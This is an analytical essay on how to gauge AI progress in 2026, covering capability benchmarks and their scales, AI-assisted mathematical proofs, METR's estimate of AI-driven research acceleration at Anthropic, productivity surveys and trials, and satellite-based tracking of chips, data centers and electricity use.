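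Evaluators who run out of hard tests have to rely on other evidence. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and in an interview. An outside evaluation that depends on information from the company is a weaker check than a test the company can't influence.

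### Scales without equal steps

Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals like those of the Celsius scale, on which a rise from 10 to 11 degrees is as much warming as a rise from 20 to 21. Yet anyone who says that AI progress is speeding up is assuming that a measure of capability does have equal intervals. A student who scores 6 out of 10 in mathematics is probably better at it than one who scores 4, but the scores don't show that the first student is 50 percent better.

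Let c be a model's true capability and f the unknown rule that turns capability into a score. Then

rate of change of the score = f′(c) × rate of change of c.

Observers see how fast test scores rise, but not how fast capability improves. If scores start to rise twice as fast, capability may be improving twice as fast, or it may be improving at the same rate while the test gives twice as many points for the same improvement.

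METR's time horizons curve steeply upward while the Epoch index climbs in a nearly straight line, and Lewis argues that both show the same progress on different scales. Each additional 6 percent a model scores on METR's tasks roughly doubles its horizon. If horizons were proportional to capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes on METR's corrected figures) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suspects that horizons grow exponentially because the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. That time also depends on who does the task. METR's own engineers completed tasks from METR's code about ten times faster than the people it hired.

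Lewis also questions whether the two measures corroborate each other, since changes in the tests could help explain why both show progress speeding up in 2024. Around then, test designers began to publish many more tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which were the strengths of a new generation of models. METR's trend steepens at about the point where its very short tasks give way to longer ones, which magnify small differences between models. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes ten steps in a row 35 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time does so 60 percent of the time. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since a real speed-up would produce similar patterns.

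In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and the best models reached an hour by March 2025. Models crossed this range, where difficulty barely rises, around the time the trend seemed to speed up, so some of the 2024 speed-up was probably an artifact.

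The best reply to Lewis uses the same analysis. Fithian found that, outside the flat stretch, difficulty for AI rises almost evenly with the logarithm of human time, so each doubling is a step of roughly the same size. The whole rise from one hour to 27 took place above the flat stretch. Lewis could answer that the steps are equal only in the odds of passing METR's tasks, which are a narrow sample of what matters. That is a fair objection to calling AI 27 times as capable, but not to the claim that AI now completes checkable software tasks about 27 times as long as those it could complete in March 2025. Task length matters in practice because employers pay for hours of work.

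Any claim of acceleration should therefore be stated with the scale used to measure it. Time horizons are growing faster than before, but no current scale can show whether AI in general is improving faster. The same caution applies to METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, which relies on the Epoch index, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

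### Mathematicians as observers

Mathematicians can avoid the problem of scales, because a theorem has either been proved or it hasn't. In less than seven weeks in autumn 2026, AI helped settle two famous conjectures and half of another famous problem. A computer can check all three proofs line by line, which leaves human experts the smaller job of confirming that the checked statement is the one mathematicians care about.

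OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation methods is NP-hard, which makes it infeasible in practice for large cases. The release included a version in Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs, so specialists could immediately study how the proof worked. In *The Mathocalypse*, published that month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

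On October 26, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the physics of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Experts took longer to accept this proof, probably because deciding what "well defined" should mean for a physical theory takes judgment. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which it rests. The proof solves half of a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The other half, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November.

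The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, took the least time to check. The mathematician Alpöge announced on November 20 that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved it, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The next day, two organizations that maintain Lean and its library of checked mathematics endorsed the proof, expressing "full confidence" that it was correct, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). By comparison, experts took more than three years to check Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which he began posting in 2002.

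Understanding the proof will take much longer than accepting it. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code and no paper. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read all the code. According to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026), the proof still lacked a definitive mathematical explanation and recognition from the Clay institute five days after the announcement. The institute's rules require publication and then a two-year wait, so anyone who relied on the prize as a sign of transformative AI would be years late.

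These results are strong evidence of capability, because famous problems are almost never solved so close together. They are weaker evidence that AI can do research unaided, which Karnofsky's definition requires of AI scientists. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Companies also have little reason to publicize problems their models failed to solve, so a list of successes shows what AI can sometimes do but not how often.

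### When nobody can check the answer

These proofs are easy to accept because a program can check them, which also makes them easy to train for. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and is rewarded for the good ones, so the method works best where a program can tell good answers from bad. Epoch AI found progress speeding up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that harder-to-check work may not have seen the same speed-up. Attacks on ciphers are also easy to check, but business strategies and choices of research topic are not.

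METR has begun to test work that requires judgment. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Hong tested six models, including the top two on the Epoch index, on real work from Epoch's staff, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

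*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that the Epoch index implies at an 80 percent success rate with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their companies. The implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is a lag of only about 18 months, so with a constant gap, AI would soon handle work inside companies at the level the index implies today. Naam finds that the gap is growing, however, since OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the charts would predict. The comparison is rough, because Naam inferred the longer horizons from an index, while the companies measured theirs with their own methods.

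Even if AI did checkable work with perfect reliability, the economy might not grow much faster, because the remaining human work would limit growth, as it does in the model by Korinek and colleagues. In an extreme case, an unlimited free supply of mathematical proofs would transform mathematics but might have no visible effect on GDP for years.

Capability tests may therefore give stronger evidence against a transformation than for one. Suppose, as a guess, that time horizons have a 95 percent chance of doubling again if a transformation is under way, and a 60 percent chance if AI will stay specialized in checkable work. Another doubling would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and should raise a 10 percent belief in a transformation to only 15 percent. A stall would have a ratio of 1 to 8 and should cut the same belief to between 1 and 2 percent. Good results on work that requires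 judgment would be stronger evidence of a transformation, since AI that excelled at it could do far more of what companies pay people for. Those results are also the hardest to collect, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will remain difficult to establish.

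## Whether AI is speeding up research inside AI companies

Researchers at an AI company can use an unreleased model to help develop the next one, so a strong feedback loop in research could run for months before outsiders saw any of the models involved.

The quantity to watch is *AI research acceleration*, which is how many times faster a company's AI improves than it did in an earlier reference period. At a value of 2, the company makes a year's worth of the old progress every six months. In a feedback loop, where better AI speeds up further AI improvement, the number would keep rising. A single high reading might instead come from a company that sped up once and then held the new pace, so observers need several readings over time. Only the companies have the data.

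### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement so far comes from METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon chart, which assigned the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff to Anthropic for the eleven weeks ending October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR is funded by donations and took no payment, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

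METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team was not unanimous.

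The evidence visible to outsiders is a trend line. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR found that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists two results that make this figure look less certain: other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

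The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed difficulty of the test questions. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The range from 1.1 to 2.9, whose lower end is barely an acceleration, is therefore a better guide to what the benchmarks can establish.

A single jump can also look like a faster pace. Suppose that scores rise 15 points a year, a much larger model adds 7 points at once, and scores then keep rising at 15 a year. Someone who drew a straight line through the year of the jump would see a 22-point rise and conclude that progress had sped up by almost half. Anthropic's Claude Mythos may have caused such a jump. Mowshowitz notes that someone with only the public models could argue for a jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that this account fails once the unreleased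 models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a reader who redrew the graph, found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Progress can speed up without help from AI. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration in test scores seemed to have been driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic has also been hiring, and one of its researchers told METR that the hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

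METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and guesses that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. It calls this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. For now, the gain comes mostly from AI helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

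Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying that the information could help other developers go faster. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR might lose access in future if it criticized redactions.

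The redactions weaken the evidence but do not obviously bias it toward a high estimate. METR's staff saw the redacted material and still estimated about 2, although the team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz.

### A threshold at two

Anthropic uses a fixed threshold, which is a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace of progress that is attributable to AI. In April 2026 it wrote that Claude Mythos Preview fell well short of this threshold. In its August risk report, it acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

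A private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in it was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. Using numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. People who read only the public version could not tell from "not yet" how close the figure was to 2.

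METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further after reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, writing that the company's "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

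METR had also criticized the February edition of the risk report, in which Anthropic argued partly from a staff survey that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to be very informative, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. It also objected that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating it. METR accepted the conclusion anyway because its own tests and months of public use supported it, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

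A yes-or-no threshold is a poor way to report this quantity. When reasonable analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9, a company whose best estimate is near 2 can honestly report either answer. Outsiders would learn much more from the estimate and its range, and could see whether the number was climbing.

### Google's steady line

In October, by contrast, Google reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026). Argon, its newest model, scored above the trend, but Google attributed that to more compute and organizational investment.

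The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI writes over 75 percent of the lab's production code, and that the share of code changes made mostly with AI rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September. About 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. If heavy use of AI for coding were enough to accelerate AI research, Google's index should have started rising faster by now. It hasn't, though it may after a delay.

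On November 29, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases. Faisal (2026) explains in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu meant AI that helps researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and fix bugs, and that he did not claim the process runs by itself.

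Kavukcuoglu's remark is compatible with the October report, because he was talking about how much AI contributes and the report was about whether the pace had changed. Suppose a lab's researchers used to add 14 points a year to its index, but the easy ideas have run out and their own work now adds only 9. If AI adds the other 5, it has become a major factor, yet the lab is progressing no faster than before. A faster release schedule is also weak evidence that research has sped up, since a company can release variants more often without improving its best model any sooner. The four Gemini 4 models that Google launched between October 13 and November 18, for example, offered different trade-offs between speed and depth.

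He may have seen newer results, but he gave no number. The October report was at least based on a measurement, so it deserves more weight.

Google's finding and METR's are harder to reconcile, though they concern different companies, indexes and reference periods. Anthropic may really have sped up while Google has not, which would fit the lower figure METR got when it included all developers' models. Google's index might also miss an acceleration if its tests are too easy for current models or if progress was unusually fast in its earlier reference period. Outsiders can't tell whether either explanation is right, because Google's index is private, as is most of METR's evidence. They can conclude that the acceleration had not shown up everywhere by October.

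### Why people misjudge their own speed

A simpler method is to ask researchers how much faster they work. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model sped up their personal work about twelvefold. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it has good reason to distrust such estimates.

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked on real issues in software projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent, but the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

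The trial is out of date as a measure of AI, since the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. It is still good evidence of how poorly people can judge AI's effect on their own work, because experienced professionals were wrong about whether AI had sped up or slowed down work they had just done.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and soon found that it could no longer run the experiment properly. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half the work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could tell how long any one task had taken.

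The refusals probably lower the estimate. If ten developers save 10 percent of their time with AI and another ten save 50 percent, the average is 30 percent. If half of the second group refuses to take part because they hate working without AI, the average among the remaining developers is 23 percent. The raw results did show some evidence of a speed-up, and Becker and colleagues think it likely that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but they call their data only very weak evidence of how much.

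METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which no participant had to work without AI. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is the gain from one model to another, so it excludes any gain from using Opus 4.6 instead of no AI. It also comes from a single task that a computer can score, the type of work where AI is strongest.

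Surveys are easy to run, so companies still use them. According to *wunan's Shortform*, an Anthropic model document reported that heavy users estimated their speed-up at a median of 2x and a mean of over 3x. For Mythos, the company's staff estimated about 4x. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, disputes the 4x estimate and offers low-confidence guesses of about 1.55x overall and 1.75x for research engineering. It asks Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026), which ran its own survey of AI users in the spring, found surveys "flawed but useful" and thinks their worst problem is that people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions.

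Self-reports could still show a trend if the same people answered the same question every month, because a constant exaggeration would cancel out. The published figures come from different groups answering different questions, so the rise from 2 to 4 to 12 is weaker evidence of a real increase than it seems.

### Half the job is not coding

Even a correct answer about personal speed would overstate how fast a company improves, because AI does not speed up every part of the work equally. If a share c of a researcher's time goes on coding and AI makes coding k times faster, the same work gets done

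1 / ((1 − c) + c/k)

times as fast.

| Share of time spent coding | Coding 2 times faster | Coding 8 times faster | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 1.60 | 2.91 | 4.00 |

If a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on coding and the rest on reading, planning and meetings, AI that made coding instant would at most double the researcher's speed. Making coding 8 times faster would already make the researcher about 1.8 times as fast overall. Any gain beyond doubling has to come from AI that helps with the other 20 hours.

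The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but faster coding changes which work is worth doing. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. If a researcher can run ten experiments instead of spending a week working out which one is best, coding has replaced some of the thinking, and the gain can exceed 2.

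Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate that gain in a note that METR (2026) published on July 8. He began with a figure from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*: in the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa used a standard economic formula in which output is the product of the inputs, each raised to the power of its share. With half of research time going on code before AI, and no help with anything else, research output rises by

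8^0.5 = 2.83.

He then varied how easily code can substitute for other work, and the result barely changed. If code and other work are strong complements, extra code adds little. But then AI must have made coding at least 23 times faster per hour to explain 8 times as much code, and the time this frees up for other work almost offsets the low value of the extra code.

Kwa's assumptions fail if research needs code and other work in strictly fixed proportions. Researchers who no longer had to code could then do at most twice as much of everything else, and so use at most twice as much code. If they produced 8 times as much, three quarters of it would be useless. Kwa considers this implausible because people would not sensibly write so much useless code, but a skeptic could reply that they evidently do.

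Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, and correcting for the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2.1. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thought that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code, for which the same formula gives about 1.6. Some readers replied that much of the new code goes into products rather than research. One of them, a developer, said that good product ideas were the bottleneck, and that testing more ideas had not produced good ones any more often.

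Kwa's best defense is the timing. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI was already writing most of it, and reached 8 times two quarters later. AI-written code would have had to become much wordier in six months to explain that increase. Kwa settled on an estimate of about 2.5 and acknowledged that others at METR disagreed. More generally, Rush seems right that no single metric will show what is happening this early.

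Researchers also need computers to run experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested that a company's pace of progress varies roughly as

(researcher speed)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45.

With compute fixed, researchers who work 2.83 times as fast make progress 1.77 times as fast. They would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of progress. If the Slack answer of 12 were right, faster researchers alone would make Anthropic's models improve nearly 4 times as fast, about twice what METR found.

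METR's figures lead to an estimate close to Kwa's. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers would have to work about 2.9 times as fast to reach that pace. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because Kwa's estimate is for the spring and METR's is for October, and the exponents are guesses.

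### What Ajeya Cotra would measure instead

Executives often announce what share of their code AI writes. In an interview reported in Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, Cotra says she thinks the share of code changes that AI both mostly writes and mostly reviews matters more. If people have to read every change, they limit the pace however fast AI writes. If a high share of changes passed without much human involvement, this limit would be disappearing.

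By Google's figures, 91 percent of its code changes were mostly AI work by September, but only about 12 percent did not need repeated human guidance or contributions. The second number is much closer to Cotra's, though it doesn't show who reviewed the changes. It has far more room to rise, so it could still distinguish a company on the way to automated research from one whose programmers have better tools.

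Cotra would also look at how much authority companies give AI over higher-level decisions, such as which experiments to run. She wants companies to run randomized trials when they give staff a new internal model, and to publish their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months. Companies usually announce scores when they release a model, so one that was far ahead could release a model slightly better than its competitors' and keep its stronger models to itself.

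Her measures could also mislead if a company racing its competitors let AI review code before AI was good at it. The share of changes made without human involvement would rise only because the company had lowered its standards. In that case, the capability index would not rise any faster, or bugs would start to slow the work down. If the share rose and the index began rising faster in the same months, while compute grew no faster than before, a feedback loop would be by far the most likely explanation.

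## Chips, data centers and electricity

Outsiders can observe much of what a company's AI research requires, even though they can't see the research itself. AI runs on specialized chips, and the largest data centers draw as much electricity as cities. These inputs also come early, because a company has to build or rent a data center before it can train a model there.

### Who sees a data center coming

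Grid operators are often the first to learn of a planned data center, since developers must request a connection to get power from the grid. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, reported new demand in 2024 that came largely from planned data centers. Such requests overstate future demand because a developer may ask several utilities about one project. Once a site is running, the operator can see its load almost immediately, but not what the computers are doing.

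Analysts can use satellite images to track an AI data center from the time land clearing begins. At Horinger, a campus that the Chinese company Huawei owns in Inner Mongolia, clearing began in October 2023 and the first AI building was running by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which gave analysts 20 months' notice. Epoch last updated that page on November 6, 2026, about eleven weeks after the date of its newest image, August 20. Images also show when work stops, as it did in January 2025 at the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Epoch publishes its method, but the research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model only to companies, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes.

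Chip suppliers know their orders well in advance, while the public must wait for quarterly earnings reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines those reports with analysts' estimates and media coverage. Its 90 percent confidence intervals typically extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Epoch assumes that a chip takes about three months to go from sale to use.

Energy agencies report last. The standard estimate of US data center electricity use in 2023 came out in December 2024, almost a year after 2023 ended.

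### From cooling fans to computing power

A computer turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so the size of a building's cooling system reveals roughly how much power its computers can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to make the estimate. Analysts find a site through news, company announcements or permits, then look for three features that distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. They count the cooling units and estimate the capacity of each from the number and size of its fans, using a formula that Epoch fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. Then

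IT power = (capacity per unit × number of units) / cooling overhead,

where *IT power* is the power that reaches the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Backup diesel generators usually need an air-quality permit, which lists their number and size and so provides a cross-check.

Epoch expects 80 percent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity in the permit. But an early estimate for Fairwater came to 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

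In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated how much of the campus's capacity was in use. They excluded one of its three zones because the buildings there had too little cooling for AI chips. The other two zones had four finished buildings, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. Three of the four appeared to be running, based on water vapor above the cooling towers and the colored ghosts that turning fan blades leave in images. Epoch also reduced the capacity because only about 76 percent of racks in the area were reportedly in use, which left 170 megawatts.

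Cottier and Bye then assumed that the racks held the chips Huawei had been selling four months earlier, which gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips. To compare sites that use different chips, Epoch counts in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of operations per second. A 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, and the estimate for the three buildings is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

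Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has 1.1 million, about 14 times as much as Horinger. If the Colossus 2 figure is exact, the uncertainty in Horinger's estimate means the ratio could be anywhere from 8 to 31, so Horinger is far smaller in any case.

Colossus 2's lead over Horinger is smaller in electricity than in computing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts of IT power, 5.6 times Horinger's 170. Each megawatt at Colossus 2 supports about 2.5 times as much computing, because Horinger's Huawei chips are less efficient. The largest site by power, at 1,037 megawatts, is in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Amazon runs it for Anthropic.

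### The totals in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which about 16 million were running. The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. If total capacity sold grew at the same rate in 2026, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

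That is very fast growth, but it shows no sign of speeding up. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown since 2024, though they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. As of late 2026, there was no evidence of a feedback loop in the global supply of chips.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that US investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. With GDP a little over $30 trillion, that is more than $400 billion a year. In June, Epoch expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

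The AI companies' spending on computing is growing faster than the supply of chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Both companies are probably taking a growing share of the world's compute, so their supply could accelerate while the global total grew steadily.

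Figures for electricity are older and cover all data centers, including those that do no AI work. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. In the United States, data centers used 4.4 percent of electricity in 2023, and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. The top of that range is almost twice the bottom, even though the projection covered only five years.

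Epoch AI estimates that AI computing alone drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, comparable to New York State's peak demand of about 31 gigawatts. It calculates this by adding up the maximum power of all the chips in its sales estimates and multiplying by 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and other equipment.

Spending and electricity should not count as two separate signals. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* finds that the power drawn per dollar spent on chips has stayed roughly flat, so an observer who knows how much companies have spent can predict most of the rise in power demand.

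### One gigawatt

A site that draws 1 gigawatt all year uses

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 terawatt-hours.

One new site would be too small to pick out in national electricity figures. US power plants generated about 4,300 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration, so the site would use 0.2 percent of the total. US generation fell by about 50 terawatt-hours between 2022 and 2023, largely because 2023 was mild, and it would take six sites of this size to use that much.

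The neighbors of a gigawatt data center would notice it immediately. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, so the data center would add the demand of a slightly larger city at a single site. New Zealand's peak demand is about 7 gigawatts, and one such data center would increase it by about a seventh. The local utility has to find the generating capacity and build the substation and lines, and spare power plants a thousand miles away wouldn't help much. A build-out can therefore raise electricity prices in one region while national electricity use barely changes.

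Converting the gigawatt into chips takes two more steps. Some of the power never reaches the computers. Epoch assumes that a site's peak power is 1.2 times its IT power at the big cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere. At 1.2, the computers get 833 megawatts. A current chip draws about 1,000 watts, and the rest of its server and the network need about 74 percent more, or 1,740 watts in total. That gives

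833,000,000 / 1,740 ≈ 480,000 chips.

At 1.4, a gigawatt would support about 410,000 chips. If the gigawatt is an estimate from cooling equipment, Epoch's usual uncertainty, a factor of 1.4 in either direction, widens the range to roughly 340,000 to 670,000. The type of chip matters even more. Nvidia's B200 has about the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so 480,000 of them provide 1.2 million H100-equivalents. With Huawei's chips, at the ratio Epoch found in Horinger, the same power would support only about 400,000 H100-equivalents. Either way, the site would cost around $30 billion by Epoch's rule of thumb.

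### The telecom boom

Chips and data centers are leading indicators because companies build them in expectation of demand, which may not come. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid optical fiber across the United States on the mistaken assumption that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a claim that WorldCom executives repeated for years. Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, researchers at AT&T Labs, estimated in 1998 that it was doubling only about once a year. Over three years, the first rate multiplies traffic by about 2,000 and the second by 8. Engineers were also learning to send many more signals down each strand, so the traffic needed less fiber. In 2002, WorldCom and another large carrier, Global Crossing, went bankrupt with most of the industry's fiber still unused.

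Fiber spending would have looked like strong evidence of an economic transformation until shortly before the collapse. Traffic kept growing, and the internet did change how people work and shop, but investors had misjudged when the fiber would be needed.

AI spending is just as ambiguous. Investors would fund a build-out of this size if a transformation were under way or if they only believed one was, so the spending is probably not much more likely with a transformation than without one. A sustained fall in chip deliveries would be more informative, because the fastest paths, such as those in Restrepo's model, need compute to keep growing.

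How heavily companies use the equipment is a better test than how much of it they buy. Most of the fiber was never used, whereas about four fifths of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were already running, and Epoch attributes the rest to normal installation delays. Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for *tokens*, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. This is the best evidence against a glut, but it is not conclusive, because customers might use much less AI if they had to pay its full cost.

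If there is a glut, it should become obvious sooner than it did with fiber, which can sit unused in the ground for a decade until traffic grows. About two thirds of the cost of an AI site is hardware, which ages quickly. Epoch found that developers published the last frontier model trained on a given chip a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release. Companies whose spending exceeds their cash flow also have to borrow or draw on savings, and lenders may pull back even before the hardware ages. That could halt construction even if AI were working well, so a slump in building would not by itself show that the technology had failed.

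### What the totals would hide

AI can grow faster than its inputs when efficiency improves. During the 2010s, companies moved their computing from inefficient server rooms to large cloud sites, and digital services grew much faster than their electricity use. Mytton argues in *AI data center energy in 2026* that AI companies have little of this saving left to make, because they start out in efficient buildings. Electricity use should therefore track the growth of AI more closely than it tracked the growth of earlier digital services.

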